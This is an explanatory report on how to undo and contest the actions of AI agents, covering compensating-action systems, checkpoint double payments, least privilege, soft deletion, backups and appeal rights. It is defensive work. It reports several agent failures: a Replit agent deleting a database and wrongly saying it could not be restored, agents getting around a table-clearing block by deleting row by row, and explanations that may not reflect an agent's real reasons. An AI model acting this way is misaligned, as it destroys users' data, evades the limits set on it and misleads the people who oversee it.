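Some tasks take too long for a database to hold a transaction open. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a task into a saga, a series of smaller transactions that each have their own compensating action. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) writes the steps as *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and the compensating actions as *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. Each step takes effect immediately. If *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, then *C*ⱼ₋₂, and so on back to *C*₁.

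Say an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car. It cancels the bookings in reverse order, first the hotel and then the flight, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has opened a bank account and deposited money has to withdraw it before closing the account.

SagaLLM applies this to groups of agents and keeps a record of completed steps outside the model. The record is useful because a model that loses track of what has happened can't be relied on to undo it. In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four models a problem about driving guests to a wedding, then announced a traffic jam at 1:00 pm. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver named Pat set off for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng tested four planning problems and reported no success rates, so their tests illustrate the design but don't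 measure how often it works.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) takes most of the recovery from failed tool calls out of the model's hands. RAC logs every tool call. When one fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a model to find another tool that could do the job. If neither works, RAC goes back through the log, compensates for every completed step, and reports to the agent what was undone. Developers can specify that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", or leave a model to work it out.

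Adding RAC to a standard agent raised its success rate from 82% to 97% on simulated airline requests, from 90% to 100% in retail, and from 45% to 99% in telecoms. Handing a request to a person also counted as success. In telecoms, SagaLLM scored 100% but completed only 2% of the requests itself, while the agent with RAC completed 99%.

In a harder test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking was certain to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. RAC did this in two runs out of three, SagaLLM in one and the standard agent in none. When Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the team had to repair SagaLLM's code before testing it. Still, the results give no reason to think a better model makes undoing actions reliable.

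Undoing actions can also create needless work. On a scheduling problem with no solution, and with the usual limits removed, SagaLLM ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. In a real booking system, each one might carry a cancellation fee.

### What each system can undo

Ding and colleagues observe that designers disagree about where recovery should happen. Some rely on compensating actions, and others on a lasting log or a check before release. The choice determines which mistakes each system can't fix.

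| System | What it holds back | What it undoes | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | No outside actions | Changes inside the agent's workspace | Anything outside the workspace |
| STRATUS | Commands without an undo, which it refuses | Changes that make a cloud service's health worse | Harm that its health score misses, and some application data |
| SagaLLM | Nothing, once the user has approved the plan | Completed steps, through compensating actions | Steps that have no compensating action |
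| RAC | Nothing | Completed steps, through compensating actions | Steps with no known compensating action, which it treats as harmless |
| Atomix | Actions with the label "irreversible" | Bookings and other reversible actions | Fees, and anything that people outside saw before the undo |
| Cordon | File changes and outside actions | Anything it has not yet released | Released actions, and changes by tools that bypass it |

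The difference between STRATUS and RAC matters most when an action has no known undo. STRATUS blocks the action, while RAC allows it and skips it during recovery, because otherwise RAC would flag harmless actions such as printing text to a screen. If a marketplace's fraud list had no tool for withdrawing a report, RAC would leave the report in place and treat it as if it had no effect.

The success rates are not comparable, since each team used its own tasks and models. The results also come from research systems. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 26 coding-agent harnesses and found that none offered a way to compensate for outside effects. Only 19 of 128 reports of real use described a full recovery.

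### Undoing the marketplace's mistake

The marketplace's agent suspended an innocent seller, held a payout of 4,000 euros, cancelled twelve orders and refunded the buyers, emailed them, and reported the seller to a shared fraud list. Running these steps backwards gives a first plan for undoing them:

1. Withdraw the fraud report, if the list allows it.
2. Send the twelve buyers a correction.
3. Invite the buyers to order again, and pay the seller for the profit on any sales that don't come back.
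4. Release the payout, with interest.
5. Reopen the seller's account.

The plan is flawed because buyers can't order from a suspended seller. The marketplace could cancel their orders without an open account, but it has to reopen the account before it invites them back. The right sequence depends on what each compensating action requires, and it isn't always the reverse of the original steps. Here, the marketplace should withdraw the report and reopen the account immediately, then release the payout and write to the buyers.

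The order of the original steps matters even more. Suppose the seller objects three hours after the suspension and sends proof that the orders came from a newspaper article. The table compares an agent that sends the emails and the report first with one that suspends the account, holds the payout, pauses the orders, and waits 24 hours before doing anything else.

| | Emails and report first | Emails and report last, after a 24-hour hold |
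|---|---|---|
| **Who has heard the accusation** | Twelve buyers and any marketplace that has checked the list | Only the seller and the marketplace's own staff |
| **State of the orders** | Cancelled and refunded | Paused |
| **What the marketplace must do** | Carry out all five steps of the undo | Delete the unsent emails and report, resume the orders, release the payout and reopen the account |
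| **What remains afterwards** | Suspicion among buyers, lost sales and perhaps a closed account elsewhere | Three hours of lost sales and some late deliveries |

During the hold, the marketplace can cancel the emails and the report before anyone outside sees them. The seller can use this time only if the suspension notice mentions the pending report.

If nobody objects, the marketplace should release the refunds first, then the emails, and the fraud report last, so that the most damaging message is still unsent if something breaks partway through. No system can guarantee that several outside companies will all accept their messages or all reject them. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, one message may go out and the next may fail, and Atomix can only retry, stop and record which ones went out.

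Holding the report has a cost when the seller really is a fraudster, because other marketplaces get the warning a day late. Suppose that delay costs them 500 dollars on average, a false report costs an innocent seller 10,000 dollars, and innocent sellers object in time in half of cases. If *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong, the hold is worthwhile when

*p* × 0.5 × 10,000 > (1 − *p*) × 500,

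which means when *p* is above about 9%. For an agent that is almost always right about fraud, sending the report at once would do less harm overall, although the innocent sellers would bear nearly all of what remained.

### When other people have changed the same thing

While the seller's account is suspended, the marketplace's finance team might also suspend it over unpaid fees. If the agent then restores the account's old status, it lifts both suspensions. A better design records each reason for a suspension separately, so that undoing the fraud suspension leaves the one for unpaid fees in place.

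More generally, the harness should check, before restoring anything, whether the current state still matches the one the agent left. If it does, the harness can restore the old version. If not, it can try a three-way merge like the one Waghmare and Sufi tested, and leave any conflicts to a person. Some products don't separate changes well enough for this. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects problems from 12 agent frameworks, including a complaint that undoing one agent's work in Cursor, a code editor, also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

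Systems can also prevent conflicts between agents rather than undo them afterwards. STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time, which is safe but slow when many agents share a system. Locking a customer's order only during each tool call doesn't prevent conflicts, because an agent can read the order, spend a few seconds planning, and then change the delivery address just after another agent has cancelled it.

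Atomix records what each agent has read and makes the agent start again if another agent changes that information first. Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on the same order, some trying to cancel it and others to change the address. There were about five conflicting changes per run with a lock on each call, and none with Atomix. Locking the order for the whole task also prevented conflicts, but it made the agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds. Atomix only detects changes that pass through it, so it would miss an edit that an employee makes directly in the database.

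### When the undo itself fails

Suppose the marketplace holds back the fraud report but lets everything else go ahead. Putting things right then takes four compensating actions: reopening the account, releasing the payout, making up for the cancelled orders and sending a correction to the buyers. If each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

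The undo leaves at least one thing broken in almost one case in five. For the whole undo to succeed 95% of the time, each action would have to work about 98.7% of the time.

Retrying helps a lot when faults are brief and unrelated. If every action gets a second attempt with the same 95% chance of success, each one succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all four succeed about 99% of the time. An immediate retry does little good if the payment service is down for the afternoon, and none at all if the seller has closed the bank account meant to receive the payout. RAC therefore waits between retries and attempts to distinguish temporary errors from permanent ones.

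The system also needs a rule for what to do when retries fail. In Perera and colleagues' procedure, the undo stops at the first compensating action that fails, and the user receives an error report. In the marketplace, a broken email server could then leave the payout frozen. It would be better to continue with the steps that don't depend on the failed one and hand the failed step to a member of staff. Atomix's records would help, since they list for each action whether the undo worked, whether any irreversible effect occurred, and what remains unresolved.

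A retry can itself do damage. If the bank releases the payout but its reply gets lost, the marketplace wrongly treats the payout as failed, and trying again may pay the seller twice.

### When a restored agent repeats a payment

A restored agent that has forgotten a payment can also pay twice. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank sends the money. Bob also runs the service that confirms receipts, and it returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays Bob another 500 dollars.

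Banks and other services often use a unique identifier to avoid acting on the same request twice. If a second request carries the same identifier, the service treats it as a repeat and ignores it. Ordinary software sends the same identifier when it retries, but a language model may write a different one, even on settings meant to make its output repeatable, so the bank processes the retry as a new payment. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with a simulated bank, all 10 agents restored from a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the 10 that ran without a restore did. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a similar attack in which one approval leads to two payments because the checkpoint still lists the approved invoice as unpaid.

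One remedy is for the harness to create the identifier, save it before making the payment, and reuse it on every retry. It might base the identifier on the invoice number. The amount and payee would not be enough, because a tenant pays the same rent to the same landlord every month.

ACRFence, a design proposed by Zheng and colleagues, would record every irreversible tool call in a log that survives when the harness restores the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the logged ones. If an agent that had already paid Bob 500 dollars tried to pay him again under a new reference number, ACRFence would return the original receipt without paying. If the agent tried to pay someone else instead, ACRFence would block the call until someone confirmed that the change was deliberate. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, and they note that the model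 could make mistakes or that an attacker could trick it. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a checkpointing system called Crab also gives a restored agent saved responses so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

A log doesn't always show whether an action went through. If the harness crashes just after sending a payment, the log may show only that the payment was about to go out. In this situation, Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Without it, Cordon leaves a record for someone to investigate. A bill may go unpaid for a day as a result, but that is usually easier to fix than a double payment.

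Restoring an agent can also bring back permissions it has already used. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. The list has to be on the server, where rewinding the agent can't erase it.

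## The case for limiting what a mistake can destroy

A server's list of used approvals stays reliable because nobody can rewind it along with the agent. More broadly, the same reasoning supports having the database, storage service or payment system make destructive acts impossible, slow or reversible. This protection doesn't depend on the agent or its user judging correctly. Suppose an agent that should remove closed accounts misreads a date and deletes 40,000 open ones, and the employee who approved the job noticed nothing wrong. If the database hides deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them, the company can restore them all the next morning.

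Undo is less dependable when it is provided by the agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, than when it is provided by the storage service. A harness can reverse only the actions that pass through it, and it can't reverse anything if it has crashed. A storage service can protect data against every request it receives, including those from faulty agents and broken harnesses. This protection also works when the agent is wrong about what can be recovered. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and told him that nobody could restore it. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's checkpoints reversed the mistake.

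However, the service has little information about the task. It can restore the 40,000 accounts, but it has no record that the agent also emailed their owners, so someone still has to deal with the emails.

### Credentials that cover only the task

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, a principle they called least privilege. Their main reason was that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error" (paper reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Applying the principle to AI agents also makes recovery easier, because an agent with fewer permissions can make fewer changes that someone might have to undo.

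The marketplace's fraud agent needs to read orders, suspend accounts and hold payouts, but it doesn't need to write to the shared fraud list. If its credentials don't allow that, it can't add an innocent seller to the list, however high it rates the chance of fraud.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what a program may do rather than what it may not do. If an operator forgets to allow refunds, the agent's first refund fails and someone fixes the list. With a list of forbidden actions, people might not notice that the operator left out a command that empties a table until the agent has run it.

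Operators often grant too much access because it is easier. Railway, a cloud hosting company, offers credentials for a whole account, one workspace or one project. Abdelwahab admits in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. This helps explain how a coding agent working on a test task could delete the production database of PocketOS, a Railway customer.

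Separate test and production systems are meant to let an agent break the test copy without touching the data that customers rely on. The separation works only if the agent's credentials are limited to the test system and it cannot obtain others with broader access.

LeadDev describes an interruption of roughly 13 hours at AWS in December 2025 that allegedly began when an AI tool chose to delete and recreate an environment. The Decoder reports that it affected one service in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame and told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". That explanation still supports least privilege, since a narrower role could have prevented the damage whether the engineer or the agent made the mistake.

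### Deletion that only hides data

Google's chapter *Data Integrity* describes "soft deletion". The software marks a record as deleted and hides it from ordinary users and programs, but administrators can restore it for a set period, commonly 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. A cloud provider can add a second layer, "lazy deletion", which keeps data for up to a few weeks after a customer's software deletes it. Netflix's deletion platform keeps a dated journal and allows recovery within 30 days, according to InfoQ (2025).

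Hiding data protects it only if the agent can't also erase what is hidden. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps items for 30 days unless users empty it sooner. An agent told to free up disk space might well empty it. For such cases, Saltzer and Schroeder propose requiring two keys, so that no single accident can compromise the data. An agent could be allowed to move items to the trash, while only an administrator could empty it early.

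The protection also has to cover every route to the data. In April 2026, a Railway customer asked for help after losing a database volume. An employee replied in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through Railway's website. Deletions made through its programming interface, which software uses, were immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour recovery period to cover both.

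Overwriting is a separate danger because an overwritten record isn't deleted and never reaches the trash. Version history solves this by keeping the old value. But Google warns that some version histories disappear when someone deletes the item, so a system needs both a trash and version history.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

Google points out that a database with several synchronised copies will pass a mistaken deletion on to all of them, probably before anyone can step in. A copy that updates automatically is therefore not a backup.

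A backup has to be stored somewhere the agent's credentials don't work. Microsoft stores Azure customers' backups in an account separate from the customer's own subscription, and recommends keeping backups for a minimum period even after a properly authenticated request to delete them. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests that backup services refuse all destructive requests from customer accounts, including accounts that belong to software, and arrange exceptional deletions through a separate channel. The advice is about attackers, but it also suits agents because a backup service can't distinguish a mistaken agent with valid credentials from a thief with stolen ones.

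The NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than a fixed number of backups. If a service keeps only the latest ten copies, an agent that damages a database and then runs the backup job ten times will replace every good copy with a bad one.

Backups limited the damage when Google Music deleted users' tracks by mistake in 2012. On 6 February, Google began running a new program to erase tracks that users had deleted. The first complaint about missing music came 29 days later, and engineers found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users. Backup tapes at another site held 436,223 of them. Staff had to recall more than 5,000 tapes by truck, and users had those tracks back a week after the complaint. The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before anyone backed them up. Google replaced most of these from its own shop and had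 users' software upload the rest again.

The recovery went fairly smoothly because the tape team had rehearsed a few weeks earlier. Google advises testing the whole restore process regularly, since a backup can be broken for months before anyone needs it.

### Delays and caps on payments and messages

Hiding a payment or an email doesn't undo it once the recipient has it, but the service can wait before sending it. A bank might hold an agent's transfers for a day, and a mail server might hold the agent's messages for an hour, each with a cancel button that works even if the agent has crashed. The NCSC warns that a delay helps only if someone receives an alert, and the alert has to arrive even when the owner's other systems are down.

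A daily cap limits the damage when nobody notices a mistake in time. The most an agent can lose is roughly the cap multiplied by the number of days before someone stops it. If the agent that misread the refund policy had a cap of 500 dollars a day at the payment provider, and an employee spotted the error after three days, it would lose about 1,500 dollars instead of 50,000.

Recipient caps work the same way. A mail server that limits an agent to 20 outside addresses a day will stop a mistaken message from reaching 10,000 customers. It won't stop a single email that contains a password, and a cap on refunds applies equally to a faulty batch and a genuine one after a product recall.

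### Setting the undo window

The undo window has to be longer than the time people usually take to notice a mistake and act on it. Suppose that at 4 pm on Friday an agent emails a customer a quotation with a zero missing. The mail service holds every message for 30 seconds, which is long enough for a person who sees the wrong attachment just after pressing send. But nobody is watching the agent, and a colleague doesn't find the error until 4 pm on Monday. Even a 48-hour hold would have ended on Sunday afternoon, while the office was closed.

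The table shows which common windows would still be open when someone notices a mistake.

| Protection | Noticed after 10 seconds | Noticed after 3 days | Noticed after 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email held for 30 seconds | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Deletion reversible for 48 hours | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Daily backups, each kept for 6 days | Open, but up to a day's work is lost | Open, but up to a day's work is lost | Closed |
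| Deleted data hidden for 60 days | Open | Open | Open |

An operator should consider mistakes that take a long time to discover, as well as typical ones. If half of an agent's mistakes are discovered within an hour but a tenth take more than a week, a 48-hour window is too short for at least that tenth. Google has found that people report or detect most data problems and hijacked accounts within 60 days, so it sees little reason to hide deleted data for longer than that before erasing it.

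Backups guarantee less time to undo a mistake than their storage period suggests. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. If a mistake happens just before a monthly backup, the last good monthly copy is already almost 30 days old. It will be deleted about 59 days later, and the schedule guarantees no longer window than that. Weekly copies guarantee 20 days, and daily copies guarantee 5.

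How long deleted data should stay recoverable depends on whether the extra storage costs less than the losses it prevents. Suppose 1% of an agent's deletions are wrong and each one that can't be reversed costs $500, an average of $5 per deletion. If 2% of the mistakes are discovered between day 30 and day 60, hiding the data for a second month instead of erasing it saves an average of 10 cents per deletion. Storing a customer's address for another month costs far less than that, but storing hours of video may cost more.

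Noticing mistakes sooner can be better than having a longer window to undo them. Google checks Gmail's stored data every day, so if a bug makes the data inconsistent, its engineers find out within 24 hours. The marketplace could notify the seller as soon as the agent suspends the account, because the seller is likely to spot a mistake before the staff does.

### Sandboxes and previews

A sandbox is a workspace where an agent can run commands without reaching anything outside it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) presents one that runs harmless commands directly, blocks a list of destructive ones, and takes a snapshot before any other command. It behaved as intended in all 80 trials. Installing a package took 6.5 seconds instead of 4.7, mostly because the sandbox first copied the whole 250-megabyte workspace.

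Yan's sandbox restores the snapshot only when a command reports an error. If a command deletes the wrong folder without an error, the sandbox counts it as a success and discards the snapshot. Keeping snapshots for a few days would give users time to notice the mistake and restore the folder.

A preview shows what an action would change without changing it. Railway's "staged changes" collect an agent's or user's edits into a list that someone can review, and nothing takes effect until that person deploys them. Previews normally rely on a reader's judgement, but a database can also check one automatically. If an agent is asked to delete one customer's records and the preview lists 40,000 records, the database can block the deletion. As with approval prompts, the facts in a preview have to come from the service, not the agent, and the service should check them again just before acting.

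Operators can also keep agents from carrying out dangerous steps themselves. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that agents should leave critical jobs, such as deleting dormant accounts, to fixed scripts. A script follows known steps with set credentials and can write an "undo file" that records the original state.

### Waiting, storage and the duty to erase

When the agent is right, as it usually is, a delay makes a buyer wait an extra day for a refund, or a supplier for a payment. Hidden deletion mostly avoids this problem, because the record disappears from view at once and only its final destruction waits. It therefore makes sense to use long windows for deletions and short ones for payments and messages, and to let a second person release an urgent payment early. However, hidden data still takes up space, so an agent trying to free a full disk may see no improvement and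 delete more.

Storage costs are easier to manage. Google suggests keeping expensive snapshots for a few days and cheaper copies for longer. Lazy deletion can still be too costly for a service that creates and discards large amounts of data every day.

The conflict with privacy is harder, because people can have a legal right to make a company erase their data, and a company that keeps everything in case of mistakes would violate it. The usual compromise is to keep deleted data only until a fixed date. Google typically finishes deleting cloud customers' data from active systems within about two months, and its backups hold snapshots for up to 180 days. Google Cloud says any recovery period has to fit within the overall timeline for deletion. An operator could also set a short recovery window when a person has asked for erasure, and a longer one when an agent has decided on it alone or a complaint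 is pending.

### Small deletions and disclosed secrets

Narrow permissions still leave room for gradual damage. An agent that may delete single records but not whole tables can still empty a table row by row. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) found in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that some agents switched to deleting rows after the database blocked them from clearing a table. Removing permission to delete rows would prevent this, but many agents need that permission for their work.

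Hiding deleted rows and limiting how fast an agent can delete them is a better answer. Google suggests an alert when deletions across all users reach ten times the level they normally stay below 95% of the time. If an agent deletes 40 rows or fewer in 95% of hours, the alert would come at 400 an hour. A database could also stop accepting deletions at that point. An agent that stays below the limit could still delete thousands of rows a day, so the rows need to stay recoverable long enough for someone to notice.

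None of these protections can undo a disclosure, such as the emails to the twelve buyers. The marketplace can only restrict beforehand what the agent can read and whom it can tell. If the marketplace withholds the fraud list from the agent, it will be somewhat slower to warn others about real fraudsters, because an analyst has to send each report.

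## The case for giving affected people a way to contest

The operator controls approval steps, undo and narrow permissions. A marketplace that believes a seller is a fraudster has no reason to use its undo, however well it works, and the seller can't use it. The seller needs a way to tell the marketplace it is wrong and get someone to act on that.

The person harmed by an agent often had no part in the task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 reported failures. In one, an agent testing what a booking service would let it do removed another member from a waitlist. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The agent's user could at least ask it to reverse the removal, but the member had no link to either of them. In another case, Amazon copied details from independent retailers' websites and listed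 their products, sometimes with the wrong price or stock. The retailers did not know about the listings, so they could not object.

Affected people may also have information that the agent lacks. The seller can prove that a newspaper article brought in the extra orders and that the old bank closed, facts that no model could have inferred from the order data alone.

People need a hearing even when an agent's error rate is low. If an agent suspends 10,000 sellers a year and is right 99% of the time, it wrongly suspends 100 of them, and the 9,900 correct decisions don't reduce their losses.

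Some people think those affected by a decision are owed a hearing whether or not it improves accuracy. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. Many submitters accepted contestability as a principle in its own right, and a couple called it a democratic right. Others valued it only as a means to fairness or accountability. An organisation that takes this second view may choose a different means, such as giving people an explanation but no appeal.

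### From correcting a score to arguing a case

Hirsch and colleagues (2017) worked on software that evaluated psychotherapists, so its users were both trained experts and the people being assessed. As Lyons and colleagues describe it, the team wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record disagreement. They proposed four strategies: test the model to make it more accurate, make its output understandable and traceable, train the users, and keep monitoring for systemic problems.

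Almada (2019) proposed "contestability by design", in which a representative sample of affected people takes part in designing the system before it makes any decisions. The finished system then gives each person information about a decision and a way to challenge it. Before launching the agent, the marketplace could ask sellers which innocent events might look like fraud, and someone would probably mention changing banks.

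Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, also wants contestability built in, but rejects the view, attributed to Almada, that human intervention is the only way to handle a challenge. Interpreting the EU's right to contest automated decisions, Sarra argues that contesting requires an exchange of arguments. The person has a right to be heard, to present evidence, and to get a decision from someone equally distant from both sides. An employee who rechecks the agent's work and confirms it without hearing from the seller would not meet that standard, and neither would a review by the team that configured the fraud agent.

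Bayamlıoğlu (2021) dealt with what a person needs to know in order to mount a challenge. According to Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, the answer includes records of the model's state, its inputs and the decision rules at the time. Alfrink and colleagues combined this with other research into a framework of five features:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
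- controls that let people correct or override a decision
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders examine the whole system

The framework also covers how organisations develop and monitor their systems. It combines other people's proposals, and *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledged that nobody had validated it.

### A personal remedy or a way to change the system

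The main disagreement is over what a challenge should achieve. Most of the Australian submissions treated contesting as a way to protect one person after a decision, much like an appeal to an ombudsman or a court. Lyons and colleagues show the weakness of this view with Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which matched welfare payments to tax returns and automatically sent people debt notices. Some people won challenges to their debts at a tribunal, in some cases because of faults in the scheme itself. The government kept using the scheme on everyone else, and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action began.

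An appeals process can help keep a bad system in place. Lyons and colleagues cite a finding by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that governments have pointed to their appeals processes as a reason to resist reform.

Almada and Alfrink's team therefore want people to be able to challenge the system's design as well as its decisions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found that people already do this. Unions and professional associations often contest a use of AI before it has harmed anyone, and some challengers object to a use no matter how well the technology performs. For example, a sellers' association might argue that agents should never report anyone to a shared fraud list, even if the reports are nearly always right.

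Fixing the system isn't enough either. US proposals have concentrated on system-wide rules, but *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people are entitled to fair procedures. An audit might show that the marketplace's agent is 99% accurate, but it would not reopen an innocent seller's account.

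The two aims support each other if the marketplace treats each successful challenge as evidence about the agent. Suppose one fault led the agent to suspend 40 innocent sellers, and ten of them complain. If the marketplace corrects only those ten cases, the other 30 sellers stay suspended. It can find them by searching its records for other suspensions based on the same evidence. It should recheck these accounts rather than reopen them all automatically, because some will belong to real fraudsters.

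Individual challenges also put the work on the people harmed, some of whom have less time, money or knowledge than others. Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting third parties represent people, allowing groups to appeal together, and publishing appeals so that people can compare their treatment.

### What a person needs in order to contest

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason, or a reason they cannot check. They may have evidence but nowhere to present it, or face a reviewer who follows no clear standard. Or they may win and nothing changes. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Of the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart cautions that this gap almost certainly reflects which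 cases reach the courts.

Agents add two more problems. They can act on people who never find out, and they can finish the damage before anyone reviews it. Together with the need to fix the fault for others, this gives seven requirements:

1. Notice, through a channel the person can still use. A seller who is locked out of an account can't read a message inside it.
2. Reasons specific enough to answer. A seller can't rebut "suspicious activity", but can explain a sudden rise in orders.
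3. A way to submit evidence, including documents of a kind the agent never considered.
4. A reviewer with the authority to change every part of the outcome, a published standard to apply, and no stake in defending the agent.
5. A pause in the harmful effects during the review, as far as that is safe.
6. A remedy that covers everything the agent did. Reopening the account does not withdraw the fraud report.
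7. Correction of the same fault for other people.

A remedy also has to last. Wang and colleagues describe a German journalist whom Microsoft's Copilot falsely portrayed as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The false claims disappeared but returned after three days.

The fourth requirement has critics. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. That is a good reason not to have people review every decision, but a challenge gives the reviewer different cases and new information. Suppose half of the 100 innocent sellers contest their suspensions, along with 5% of the 9,900 fraudsters. The reviewer then sees 50 innocent sellers among 545 cases, or about 9%, compared with 1% of all suspensions. The reviewer also has documents that the agent never saw. Almada suggested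 checking whether human review helps by comparing its results with those of the automated process, and the marketplace could do this on a sample of old cases where it later became clear whether the seller was innocent.

### Pausing the harm during a review

If the seller's account stays closed for three weeks while someone reviews the case, a win may come too late to save the business. But fraudsters will also object if an objection is enough to reopen an account.

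Let *q* be the chance that a seller who objects is innocent, *s* the daily loss to an innocent seller who stays suspended, and *g* the daily loss to buyers if a fraudster is allowed to trade. The marketplace should reopen the account during the review when

*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *g*.

If *s* is 300 dollars and *g* is 900 dollars, the account should reopen only if *q* is above 75%. But the marketplace could let the seller trade while holding buyers' money until the goods arrive. If that cuts *g* to 100 dollars, the threshold falls to 25%.

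At 9%, the average objection still falls short, but evidence can change this. Suppose 40 of the innocent sellers and 60 of the fraudsters send documents that pass a quick check. In that group, *q* is 40%, so the marketplace should reopen those accounts but hold the money, and keep the other accounts closed until a reviewer has looked at them.

Each effect needs a different response. The agent can hold back unsent emails and reports as soon as anyone objects, because a short delay usually does little harm. The marketplace can keep the 4,000-euro payout on hold, since it might not be able to recover the money from a fraudster. It could still release part of the payout to a seller who would otherwise miss a payment to a supplier. If the fraud report has already gone out, the marketplace can ask the list's operator to mark it as disputed, so that other marketplaces know not to rely on it alone.

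The review also needs a deadline, with a consequence for missing it. For example, the account could reopen automatically while the marketplace holds buyers' payments. Otherwise, the marketplace could save money by employing too few reviewers, and innocent sellers would lose sales while they waited.

### The record an agent should leave

Reviewers and sellers can use these protections only if they can find out what the agent did. Of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed, 30 clearly recognised effects on third parties, but few gave those people notice or a way to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo argue that detailed logs can even replace accountability when developers can see them but the affected person cannot.

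One recommendation is to give every action an identifier and create different views of the same record. Each person then gets the information they need, and the organisation can't later give an explanation that doesn't match what happened. A colleague should not need to see the original prompt to challenge a message that an agent sent in their name.

If the marketplace holds outside messages for 24 hours, its agent could send the seller this notice by email:

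> At 10:40 today, our automated agent suspended your shop, held a payout of 4,000 euros and paused twelve orders. No employee reviewed these steps. The agent acted because you received twelve orders yesterday, compared with your usual two, and changed your bank account last week. At 10:40 tomorrow, the agent will cancel the orders, email the buyers and report you to a fraud list that other marketplaces use. If you object before then, it will wait for our appeals team to decide. You can object by replying to this email with any documents that would help. You do not need to log in.

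The seller is travelling and misses the email, so the agent sends the report the next day. The table shows the record the agent should leave for that action and how the seller and the reviewer would use it.

| Part of the record | Entry for the fraud report | What the seller needs from it | What the reviewer needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent did** | Sent a report to the fraud list at 10:40, with an action number | The accusation and a number to quote | The exact text and the tool call |
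| **On whose authority** | The marketplace's fraud team, under version 7 of its rules, with no individual approval | The name of the responsible company, and the fact that no person checked | The rule, and whether it allowed a report in this case |
| **On what evidence** | Twelve orders in a day, a new bank account, and two years without a complaint | Facts about the account, to explain or correct | The same facts with their sources, any evidence withheld from the seller, and the model version |
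| **What it changed** | Added an entry to the list, which three marketplaces have since read | The names of the three marketplaces | The time each one read it, and any action it took as a result |
| **How to reverse it** | Withdraw the entry and send a correction to the three marketplaces | What the marketplace can put right and what it cannot | The steps to take, and the people who can take them |
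| **Whom to ask** | The appeals team, with a deadline for its decision | An address that works without an account | A contact at the fraud list |

As with an approval prompt, the harness should fill in the facts itself, including any that favour the seller. It should save the first version of the record before the report goes out, and can add to it as other marketplaces read the entry.

Records like these contain personal information, so keeping them all forever would create a new risk. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting a retention period for each type of action and keeping a particular record longer once a dispute begins. The seller's copy should also leave out the buyers' names. Routine steps such as reading an order don't need their own full record.

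### Whether the agent's reasons are the real ones

A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what led to the action. The agent might cite the jump in orders even though it acted because of the new bank account, and the seller would then spend the appeal answering the wrong point. The organisation also has its own incentives, and Lyons and colleagues warn that a decision-maker could word explanations to make people less likely to contest.

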